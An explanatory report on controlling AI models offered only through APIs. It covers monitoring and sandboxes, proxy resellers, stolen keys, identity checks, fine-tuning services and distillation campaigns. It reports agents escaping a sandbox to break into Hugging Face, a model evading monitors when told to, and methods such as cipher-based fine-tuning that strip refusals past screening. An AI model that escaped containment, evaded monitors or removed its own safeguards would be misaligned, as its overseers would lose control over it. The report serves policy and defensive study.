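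Developers can limit these tools. The Frontier Model Forum describes sandboxes, closed environments with restricted access to files and networks, and rules that require human approval before an agent runs code. Developers can also limit how long an agent works unsupervised. The Hugging Face incident showed that a capable model may escape a sandbox, so developers need other ways to notice and stop it.

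*Path to Astra* treats malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to harm. Filtering requests does little to stop the second, because the user's request may be innocent. OpenAI therefore also checks the model's reasoning and actions as it works. If a check suggests that Astra is exceeding its permission, the system can pause the task in ChatGPT and ask the user to review the action. In the API, the task stops instead. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that this monitoring covers all public use of Astra with tools and requires significant computing power.

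The evidence on Astra is mixed. OpenAI gave models extremely hard or impossible tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the public service, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But Astra's reasoning traces are less useful to a monitor, and it sometimes evaded monitoring when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests with such instructions. Even so, a monitor that works because a model's reasoning traces happen to show its intentions may work less well on the next model.

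### Logs and the power to intervene

Supporters can reply that hosting a model at least leaves records and someone able to stop the activity. Anthropic used its records to find the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign and closed them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI shut down the research model, encrypted it and reconstructed what the agents had done day by day. No developer could have done the same if the models had been downloaded.

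These advantages depend on someone noticing the problem in time. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents getting online without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was.

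Anthropic took even longer to find its own incidents. Its models had broken into outside organisations as early as April, but it learned of this only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to audit 141,006 test runs, as Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. The audit missed an incident from January. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the records because there were so many, and that it found the missing runs in August while gathering material for outside investigators.

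OpenAI has since set a time limit for the most severe alerts. Staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A regulator could require something similar and extend it to internal tests, where the Hugging Face agents were running. The rule would work only if severe alerts were rare enough for staff to investigate each one.

Safeguards on hosted models can also hinder the victims of an attack. They blocked Hugging Face's attempt to analyse the attack, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own systems. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concludes that the risks of AI do not depend on whether a model is open or closed, and that governments should regulate conduct. The incident supports his view because a closed model caused the damage and Hugging Face used an open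 one in its response. It does not show that open and closed models carry equal risk, because OpenAI could still shut down the closed model.

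## Accounts, resellers and knowing who the user is

How well API-only access contains a model depends on how well the provider knows its customers. Banning an account stops the person behind it only if that person cannot open another. Request limits and lists of approved customers have the same weakness because they also apply to accounts, and an account may belong to one person, a company with thousands of employees, or a business that secretly resells access.

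### Who sees the user and who sees the request

A user's request may reach the developer directly or through other businesses. The route determines who can identify the user and who can read the request.

| Route | Who knows the user's identity | Who sees the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct account | The developer, as far as it checks | The developer |
| Cloud marketplace | The cloud company | The cloud company's systems, and the developer if the contract allows |
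| Application built on the API | The application's owner, if it asks | The owner and the developer |
| Authorised reseller | The reseller | The developer, and the reseller if requests pass through its servers |
| Unauthorised proxy service | The proxy's operator, who may ask only for payment | The operator and the developer |
| Stolen key | Nobody; the developer sees the key's rightful owner | The developer |

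Even when a customer has a direct account, the developer may know only what the customer typed into a form and what it can learn from the payment card and network address. A company's account identifies the company but not the employee using the model.

Cloud companies already collect information about their customers including names, billing addresses, card details and network addresses, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how these companies could help to regulate AI. The study treats examining customers' own data as out of scope. When a cloud company hosts a model, it may therefore know who the customer is but be poorly placed to judge their requests, and the developer that designed the safeguards may never learn the customer's name.

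When people use a model through someone else's application, the model's developer can read every request and still misunderstand how the model is being used. Anthropic investigated a network of fake dating apps whose operators used Claude to play invented people. Over two weeks Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages to users in the United States, who paid to keep chatting. The operators' instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. The operators had obtained access through resellers in China, so both the resellers and the operators were between Anthropic and the people receiving the messages.

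Sometimes the user does not know which model is answering. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One customer, probably connected with the Chinese military, submitted camera footage of a person under surveillance for analysis. The customer did not know it was using Claude, and Anthropic would not knowingly have served it. Most of the accounts that relayed the requests appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

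### Unauthorised resale

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Proxy services supply these customers anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how they work. An operator opens many accounts using false details, some with the developer and some with cloud companies that host the model. Customers send their requests to the operator, whose software forwards each one through one of these accounts and returns the answer. When the developer bans an account, the operator replaces it, within hours according to Just Security. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. It mixed requests from companies copying Claude with requests from unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to spot.

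Some operators also save their customers' conversations with Claude, usually without telling the customers, and sell the transcripts to AI developers. Anthropic also says that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, set up a proxy service through a shell company. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax, so Anthropic concluded that its purpose was to collect transcripts.

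These accounts come from a company with a commercial interest, but independent evidence of the market exists. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, services that resell access to restricted models without saying where they get it. They began with papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024. Of 2,113 papers with public code, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same services, and repeated the search until they found no new ones.

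The researchers identified 17 services, which appeared in 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. Eleven used freely available software that pools access keys and divides requests among them, so starting such a business takes little technical skill. Because the search began with academic papers, the researchers could not measure how large the whole market is or how much of its business comes from criminals.

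Customers of these services do not always get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular services by sending a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model. Two services that advertised GPT-5 returned answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The method was right 96% of the time on models whose identity the researchers knew. Some customers who try to evade the restrictions therefore get a model they could have downloaded. But all three services appeared to supply the genuine Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's strongest models at the time, so customers can still get restricted models this way.

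### Stolen keys

Anyone who obtains a customer's API key can use that customer's account. A thief does not need a false identity, because the provider has already checked the rightful owner. Stricter checks on new customers make a stolen key more valuable.

Anthropic describes how criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, collected such credentials. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for keys and passwords. The criminals also stole AI keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack more organisations, including a French retail chain.

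Programmers often leave keys where others can find them. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined add-ons that equip AI agents for particular tasks. They sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 add-ons on one marketplace, searched the code for credentials and ran the add-ons in a closed environment with dummy credentials. An attacker could have used 89.6% of the leaked credentials immediately. Debugging messages caused nearly three quarters of the weaknesses, because agent software feeds these messages back to the model. Removing a credential from the original add-on didn't solve the problem because other people had already copied it.

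*Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that a similar search of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found 572 strings that looked like API keys in posts by 101 agents. Such strings may not work as keys, and *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns against reading security companies' much larger counts as counts of usable keys. The same paper cites earlier research on GitHub in which many keys remained valid long after programmers had published them. None of these studies measures how many AI keys thieves use.

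Providers can reduce the damage from stolen API keys by letting customers restrict what each key can do, replacing keys regularly and watching for unusual activity. Customers have to do some of this work themselves, and a small business may not notice a theft until the bill arrives.

### Counting requests per account

A provider can try to detect resale and copying by limiting how much each account may use. Whether this works depends on how widely the people doing it spread their requests across accounts. The following figures come from activity that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026, and the averages are simple divisions.

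| Reported activity | Requests | Accounts or users | Average each | Average each per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three campaigns against Claude, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | Period not given |
| Busiest day of a later campaign against Claude | Nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Conversations replayed through Claude over 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot's customers' requests relayed to Claude over ten days | Nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
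| Attempts to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models over two days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 2 |

If a provider had limited each account to 100 requests in total, the operators in the February case could have sent only 2.4 million requests through their 24,000 accounts. They would have needed 160,000 accounts to send all 16 million. The same limit would not have affected an average user in the OpenAI case, who sent about four requests. A limit low enough to stop that user would have left hardly anyone able to use the service.

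A limit of 100 requests in total would be impractical, since a programmer may send that many in a day. Providers more often limit requests per hour or per day, and it is unclear whether a daily limit would have caught even the February campaigns. If the operators spread their requests over several months, the average account sent only a handful a day. Usage also varied widely between accounts. Anthropic says that one of the three campaigns sent 3.4 million requests through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of more than 3,400 each, so a limit would have caught those accounts first.

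The OpenAI figures need some caution too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an organised attempt to extract the reasoning that the company hides from users. The count of 16,000 requests, reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, covers only those that used a particular extraction method, and the same users may have sent many others. OpenAI was unsure whether a single group was responsible, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company gave no hard evidence for linking part of the activity to Moonshot.

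A provider has to compare accounts to find those that each send only a few requests. Anthropic noticed groups of accounts that shared payment methods, sent similar requests and were active at the same times. One request for help with data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of near-copies from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is collecting training material. Comparison does little against a person who opens one account and asks one dangerous question, because there is no pattern to find. It also requires the provider to analyse the conversations and payments of many innocent customers.

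Identity checks can help where per-account limits fail. An operator can get 4,000 disposable email addresses cheaply, but would find it much harder to recruit 4,000 people willing to show a passport.

### Identity checks and vetted access

Banks have long had to verify their customers' identities, mainly to prevent money laundering. The earliest detailed proposals to apply these know-your-customer checks to AI concerned companies that rent out computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argued that the US government should be able to make these companies report high-risk customers and refuse service to some. It left out small customers because covering everyone would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also require customers to document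 their intended projects. Penalties for violations could rise from fines to criminal prosecution.

Checking only customers who buy above a certain amount makes sense for computing power, because training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of it, but makes less sense for a hosted model, which can give a dangerous answer to a customer who spends a few cents. A provider would do better to base its checks on what the customer can get the model to do. It could offer a heavily filtered service to anyone with an email address, and ask for proof of identity and a professional reason before relaxing the filters for security testing or virology.

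Anthropic took a similar approach with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It reports that it has seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, although it found campaigns by seven Chinese developers against its generally available models. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that vetting works, because few organisations had access. Vetting also makes approved customers' keys attractive to thieves.

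Identity checks burden some users more than others. A large bank can appoint someone to deal with a provider's questions, while a student or an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them. Providers have often made special arrangements for such people, but Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups. It tightened the checks on all of these programmes, so honest applicants now face more scrutiny too.

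One compromise is to ask for identity documents only when an account looks suspicious. Anthropic can require proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Most customers never have to show a passport, but some honest ones will have to show one or lose access. An operator can still pay strangers to pass the check.

Identity checks also create a privacy risk. People ask chatbots about their health, their legal troubles and their employers, and a provider that can connect these conversations to a verified name holds information that thieves and governments may want. The provider can reduce the risk by having a separate company check the documents and report only whether the customer passed. Users who avoid the checks by using a proxy service may end up with less privacy, because some operators sell their customers'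 conversations.

### Regional blocks and nationality

Regional blocks are cheaper than identity checks. The provider refuses users whose network address or payment card is from certain countries. This deters casual users, but organised ones can get around it. The operators of one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used virtual payment cards and routed their traffic through home internet connections, so that it seemed to come from ordinary households. When Anthropic banned the pool, they quickly moved to a second one.

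The blocks also exclude people with harmless purposes. Most of the researchers whose papers relied on shadow APIs worked in places such as China where access is restricted. Zhang and colleagues do not consider this misconduct in itself, since the official services may be unavailable or too expensive. Relying on shadow APIs also damages the research. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the three shadow APIs.

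These researchers also give the proxy operators income, and their many ordinary requests help the operators hide the others. A provider could draw some of the researchers away by offering verified universities a legal route. That would work well if the block is meant to prevent misuse, but it would defeat a block meant to keep the capability from a rival country if that country's universities were let in.

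A rule based on nationality is even harder to apply, because a network address gives at most a location. A Canadian in Texas and an American in Toronto would both need to show documents. A company that holds an account would have to check every employee's nationality and make sure only those who qualify send requests. Anthropic had no system for this in June 2026, so an order about foreign nationals ended access for everyone.

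### Duties on resellers and shared warnings

A law could require authorised resellers, cloud companies and application owners to verify their own customers and keep records. They could also attach a fixed code to each user's requests that does not reveal the user's name. The developer could then ask them to cut off one abusive user without shutting down the whole application. The paperwork might cost a small software company more than the access it sells. Such duties would also do little about unauthorised resellers, who already break their contracts and rarely give a real name. Regulators would need help from payment companies and foreign governments to reach them.

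Safeguards also need to be consistent between the developer's own products and the versions of its models that partners host. Tom's Hardware reported that after the July campaign, OpenAI had not finished giving partner-hosted versions the same protections as its own products. Until a developer does this, an operator has a reason to buy access through a partner.

Developers can also warn one another about abusive accounts. Proxy networks often serve several customers and resell several companies' models, so an account that one provider bans may have counterparts elsewhere. Anthropic shares technical signs of abuse with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and OpenAI has passed on its findings through the Frontier Model Forum and government channels. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that three US security agencies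 have recommended such sharing. If one company wrongly flags a researcher and shares the warning, the researcher could lose access to every leading model at once. A sharing scheme therefore needs a way for people to find out why they were refused and to have errors corrected everywhere.

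## Fine-tuning services and the removal of safeguards

A provider that lets a customer retrain its model may lose control of how the model behaves, even if it knows exactly who the customer is. Several providers have sold retraining as a service, in which the customer supplies examples and the provider trains the model on them. The weights stay on the provider's servers, so an API-only rule that restricts only where the weights are kept would allow this service.

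### From uploaded examples to a tuned model

Suppose an insurance company wants a model that sorts claims by its own categories. The company writes a file of sample requests, each with the answer it wants. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. The company uploads the file, chooses a model and starts a training job, which takes minutes or hours.

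The provider screens the training file before fine-tuning begins. When GPT-4o was among the most advanced models that Microsoft's customers could fine-tune, the company's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* described a check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the check finds such content above a set level of severity, the fine-tuning job fails.

During training, the provider's software adjusts the model to make the customer's preferred answers more likely. Adjusting every weight in a large model is expensive, so providers often use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on that modifies their effect. One block of weights might be a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. An add-on made of two grids, each 4,096 by 16, has about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. This method makes training faster and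 cheaper, as Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* explains, and lets the provider store one copy of the model with a separate add-on for each customer.

The provider then tests the tuned model. Microsoft simulates conversations with it and refuses to deploy it if it gives too many harmful answers in the same four categories. Help with cyberattacks does not clearly fall into any of them. If the model passes, the customer receives a name for it and can send it requests like any other hosted model. Microsoft keeps only the verdict from these checks, which protects the customer's data but leaves an investigator little evidence if the model later causes harm.

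### Changing a model without holding it

A fine-tuning service blurs the contrast between hosted and open-weight models because the customer can alter the model but can't copy it.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals because they depend on its weights, but the provider can keep its filters, logs and account rules in place for the tuned model.

Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, points out that fine-tuning can undermine a closed model's safeguards, which creates a difficulty for regulators. This weakens the argument that a closed model poses little risk if its provider has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. A regulator who approves the original model learns little about what customers can turn it into.

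### How ordinary data affects safety

Customers who fine-tune a model can weaken its refusals without meaning to. In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a version of Meta's Llama 2 on harmless general-purpose instructions. Both models then gave more harmful answers on average.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how consistent this effect is in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two public collections of everyday questions and answers, using 14,624 pairs from each and leaving out any questions about safety. They trained five versions of each model on each collection, with five passes through the data. These versions differed only in their random settings. They gave each version 440 requests that a safe model should refuse, and a separate model judged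 whether the answers gave substantial help.

Every combination complied with substantially more requests after fine-tuning, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. In the most extreme case, Llama versions trained on the same data in the same way complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests. Even the same tuned model could refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. A provider that tests a tuned model only once may therefore approve one that would fail a second test.

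The researchers also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. Its safety fell much less, so most of the damage seems to come from the new content rather than the training process itself. *DataShield* (2026) offers a more specific explanation, that ordinary fine-tuning makes a model more compliant in general but does not stop it from recognising harmful requests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that others attribute the effect to safety training being brittle to begin with. These explanations are compatible, since greater compliance would do the most damage where refusals were already fragile.

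By contrast, when Fraser and colleagues tuned the hosted model GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it refused more of the requests than the original did. They think OpenAI had added safeguards, and the service's log recorded a check lasting about 13 minutes before the model became available. But they could not tell what OpenAI had changed or when. Some of the tuned model's answers were also more toxic than the original's, so counting only refusals would have missed part of the problem.

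OpenAI also continued monitoring after training. Partway through the experiment, it flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the test questions asked for political persuasion. The study therefore gives some support to hosted fine-tuning as a middle course, in which the customer changes the model but the provider keeps checking it. However, the study used ordinary datasets, and a customer who wants to remove the safeguards can choose data for that purpose.

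### The limits of checking one example at a time

Most screening systems judge each training example separately. They can catch a file full of instructions for making weapons, but not ordinary examples that happen to make a model less safe, because those contain nothing harmful to detect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) warns that as few as 100 such examples can pass a toxicity filter and severely weaken a model's safety.

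A better filter for training examples would not fully prevent harmful fine-tuning, because the harmful lesson may lie only in a pattern across many examples, just as someone can arrange innocent words into a coded message. If the original model might have produced every exchange in a file for an honest customer, nothing in any single exchange would justify rejecting it. A filter strict enough to reject these exchanges would also reject a great deal of ordinary work.

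*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed in practice that checking examples one at a time can miss misuse. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, got harmful information from fine-tuned OpenAI models using only individually harmless examples. Neither OpenAI's checks nor a stronger monitor that the researchers built stopped them. The same limit applies to monitoring conversations one at a time once the model is in use, because each conversation may look innocent on its own.

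They obtained only answers to multiple-choice questions, which are much less than a full set of instructions. The result is therefore better evidence about the limits of one kind of screening than about how much damage an attacker could do. Looking at many examples together could reveal the pattern, but Davies and colleagues expect this to be difficult when datasets are large and mostly harmless.

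### Checking the whole dataset and the tuned model

A fine-tuning provider holds the complete dataset, the original model and the tuned one, and can compare them before the customer gets access. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, used an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 to do this. The agent reads the data, forms a hypothesis about what the customer is trying to do, and tests it by querying both models. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

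The researchers had the agent audit eight harmful tuning jobs and five harmless ones, 20 times each. They had tuned all the models through OpenAI's service, and ordinary moderation of the data detected none of the harmful jobs. One of these jobs used a method from Qi and colleagues' 2023 work and needed only ten examples to make the model answer harmful requests of any kind. The table shows in how many audits the agent flagged a harmful job, at a false-alarm rate of 1% in audits of harmless jobs.

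| What the agent could use | Harmful audits flagged |
|---|---|
| A standard test of 330 harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The data, both models and a test adapted to the data | 47.7% |
| All tools, including summaries of the full dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

The standard test does poorly because many fine-tuned models behave normally unless questioned in a particular way. The agent can often use the training data to work out how to question them. It detected each of the eight attacks in at least some of its audits.

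These percentages are imprecise because there were only 100 audits of harmless jobs. A 1% false-alarm rate therefore means a single false alarm, and a few high scores among the harmless jobs can change the result greatly. An agent with every tool except the ability to run code flagged 4.2% of the audits of harmful jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate and 59.5% at a 5% rate. When one agent reviewed the findings of ten others, it flagged 49.4% with no false alarms. Some false alarms were partly justified, because harmless data had weakened the model's refusals.

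Even a detector of this quality could be useful, because providers handle far fewer training jobs than requests. If a provider ran 10,000 jobs a month and 20 were harmful, it would catch about 11 of them at the best rate in the table and raise about 100 false alarms, few enough for people to review. But Egler and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could still often evade their agent. An attacker needs only one success, and someone who tried three times under different names would have about an 82% chance of getting at least one job through if the chance of detection were the same each time. The agent's value therefore depends on whether the provider can keep people it has caught from coming back.

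Providers can also look inside the tuned model. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) trained probes, like those some providers use on ordinary traffic, to recognise harmful requests written in cipher, and tested them on tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The probes caught 96.8% to 100% of the harmful requests, depending on the cipher, and did well even on ciphers left out of their training. A standard moderation filter caught at most 0.2%. A separate leading model, instructed to look for enciphered messages, caught every request in most of the ciphers but only 45.8% in one.

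The probes' results are impressive, but they cover only one type of attack. The researchers did not test the probes against someone who knew about them and tried to evade them, or against the method of Davies and colleagues, which needs no code. The probes work while the customer is using the model, so they complement the pre-deployment audit but don't replace it.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares a model's internal calculations before and after fine-tuning. A second network breaks down the difference and discards the parts that mostly reflect writing style. If what remains is unusually large, the method flags the tuned model. On a model with half a billion weights, it almost perfectly separated harmless tuning from tuning in which 1% of the examples contained harmful medical advice. A method that looked for harmful answers found nothing until the share of harmful examples reached 7.5%.

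It is unclear whether Parekh's method for detecting harmful data would work on a frontier model. None of the models Parekh tested had more than about two billion weights. Parekh estimates that the smallest share of harmful data the method can reliably detect rises from about 0.3% on the smallest model to 4.5% on one with 1.7 billion weights.

Other researchers try to make the training itself safer. *Antibody* (2026) proposes reducing the influence of harmful examples on the weights, and *DataShield* proposes removing ordinary examples that are likely to lower safety. Other methods allow only weight changes that leave the model's refusals intact. All of these are easier to enforce on a hosted service, where the provider runs the training and the customer can't switch them off.

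### The closing of OpenAI's service

OpenAI is ending its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. According to OpenAI, the service closed on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July, it stopped accepting new jobs from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can run training jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice, so the closure is not evidence that the company thought the service unsafe.

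After OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service, the models that customers have already made will remain available until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. As of early August, it had announced no retirement date for GPT-4.1, one of the main models that customers could tune. If an earlier check missed a harmful fine-tuning job, the resulting model may stay in use long after the last training job has finished.

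OpenAI was already not offering its strongest models for tuning through this service. In June 2026, customers could use supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions. Reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a way to score answers instead of the answers, was available only on o4-mini. All four models date from April 2025.

Cloud companies have offered similar services. Around April 2026, Microsoft was still expanding its service for tuning o4-mini. Amazon has let customers tune Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, and Google has offered tuning for some of its Gemini models. Companies add and retire models often, so these examples don't establish which of the newest models customers can tune today. To know that, a regulator would need providers and their cloud partners to report every model that customers can tune, including any offered only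 under private contracts.

### What a rule must say about updates

An API-only condition must specify whether a fine-tuned version still counts as the approved model. If it always does, a provider could rely on tests of the original even after a customer has removed the model's refusals. If every tuned version needs its own approval, a service with thousands of customers becomes impractical. A regulator could instead approve the tuning service as a whole, including how the provider screens data and tests tuned versions. The provider would then have to run its safety tests more than once on every tuned version, because results vary, and adapt the tests to the customer's data.

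The definition of an update should cover small add-ons as well as changes to the original weights. Otherwise a provider could claim it had not changed the model, even though customers were getting quite different answers. The rule should also require the provider to keep filters and monitoring on every tuned version, since it can no longer assume that the model will refuse harmful requests.

Providers also need a record of which tuned versions come from which model. If a provider discovers a dangerous flaw and repairs the original, the tuned versions may still have the flaw. An order to withdraw a model should therefore specify whether it also covers the tuned versions.

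For the most dangerous models, a regulator could forbid customer fine-tuning altogether, or allow it only for vetted customers, until detection improves. This would hinder legitimate work such as protein research and adapting models to less common languages. Some of the people doing that work would switch to a weaker open-weight model, where no provider checks the data or the result.

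## Distillation: training another model on the outputs

A customer who cannot retrain a provider's model can still distil it by training a student model on its answers. The customer holds the student's weights and can publish them, and the provider's filters and logs do not cover what the student model does.

### From prompts to a trained student

Suppose a company wants its own model to get better at mathematics. It gathers prompts, perhaps from public problem sets or its customers' conversations, sends them to the teacher model, and saves the answers. It then discards refusals, duplicates, and answers that don't match known solutions. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers.

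Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, ran a small distillation experiment with two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. The teacher, with 14 billion weights, answered 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 general requests. The student, with 7 billion weights, trained on the full set of unfiltered answers three times. It then solved 67.8% of a set of 500 competition problems and 91.5% of a set of programming tasks. Some of this ability predated the training, because the student was already a capable model. Jiang notes that collecting a few thousand answers from a commercial API may cost only tens of dollars.

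### Why the text is enough

Training changes the student's weights so that it gives each token of the teacher's answer a higher probability. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the quantity to reduce, called the loss, is

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing the prompt and the answer so far. If the student gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the loss is about 2.41, using natural logarithms. If training raises them to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.79. Training makes many small adjustments like this across thousands of answers.

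The form of distillation that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made well known in 2015 uses more information than the teacher's written answers contain. Training uses the probability q(v) that the teacher gave to every possible token v, and reduces −Σ q(v) log p(v) at each position, where p(v) is the student's probability for the same token. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 70% and another 30%, the full distribution includes both numbers, while a written answer contains only the word that the server happened to pick.

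A hosted service usually returns only text, but a student model can still learn the teacher's probabilities from a large collection of it. If the teacher gives two possible next words probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the server samples from them at random, the first word will appear in about seven answers out of ten. The student's average loss is then lowest when it gives the two words the same probabilities. The expected loss on sampled text equals the loss on the full distribution, so someone who has only text can still distil the model, though they need more answers. If the server always picks the likeliest token, the student learns only the teacher's first choice, which is enough for most practical purposes. Text also works when the two models divide words into tokens differently, which makes full distributions awkward to compare.

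### A small case

*O1 Replication Journey – Part 2* (2024), a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, shows how few answers a distillation project may need. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers in which OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, went back over its own work. They translated these answers into Chinese and used both versions, 10,750 examples in total, to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights.

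The training examples covered only mathematics, but the student model also improved on open-ended questions and became less likely to give in to users who were wrong. A related model, trained on tens of thousands of o1's answers, narrowly beat an early version of o1 on a difficult American mathematics contest.

The student had already learned mathematics in Alibaba's much larger training run, since so few examples cannot have taught it the subject from scratch. From the new examples it mostly learned to work through a problem at length and check its steps. A weaker student would probably have gained less from them. The researchers also cautioned that a laboratory relying on this method remains limited by its teacher model.

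### The teacher as a grader

The teacher can also grade the student's answers instead of writing answers for it to copy. In reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A program can grade arithmetic, but grading an essay or a research plan takes judgment. The student's developer can send each answer to the teacher with a list of criteria and use the score it returns. If the student writes eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts, the developer needs 80,000 scores.

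A student model trained on its teacher's scores might surpass the teacher at some tasks, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Hiding the teacher's reasoning trace does little to prevent this kind of training, since the student's developer needs only the score.

Anthropic says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade answers in this way. According to the company's September 2026 findings, Xiaomi also used Claude to judge answers. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, was trying to copy another American developer's model and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade that model's answers.

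### The campaigns that companies have reported

Anthropic first accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation in February 2026, and in September it described further campaigns by Chinese developers. An exchange in the table is one request and its answer.

| Accused developer | Period | Exchanges | Purpose, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive questions |
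| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Improving training data, grading |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces, software engineering |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces |
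| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collecting and cleaning reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces |

The five later campaigns add up to about 190 million exchanges. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covers a June accusation that probably overlaps with Alibaba's 151 million, so adding the 28 million to that figure would probably count some exchanges twice. The campaigns also differ in length. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day for two weeks, roughly half Alibaba's daily average over three months.

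These totals show how heavily the companies used Claude, but they are a weaker measure of how much each student model learned from it, because they do not count training examples. Most of Zhipu's exchanges during ten days in June went into cleaning up reasoning it had already collected. DeepSeek and Moonshot also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, and Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of the results for training.

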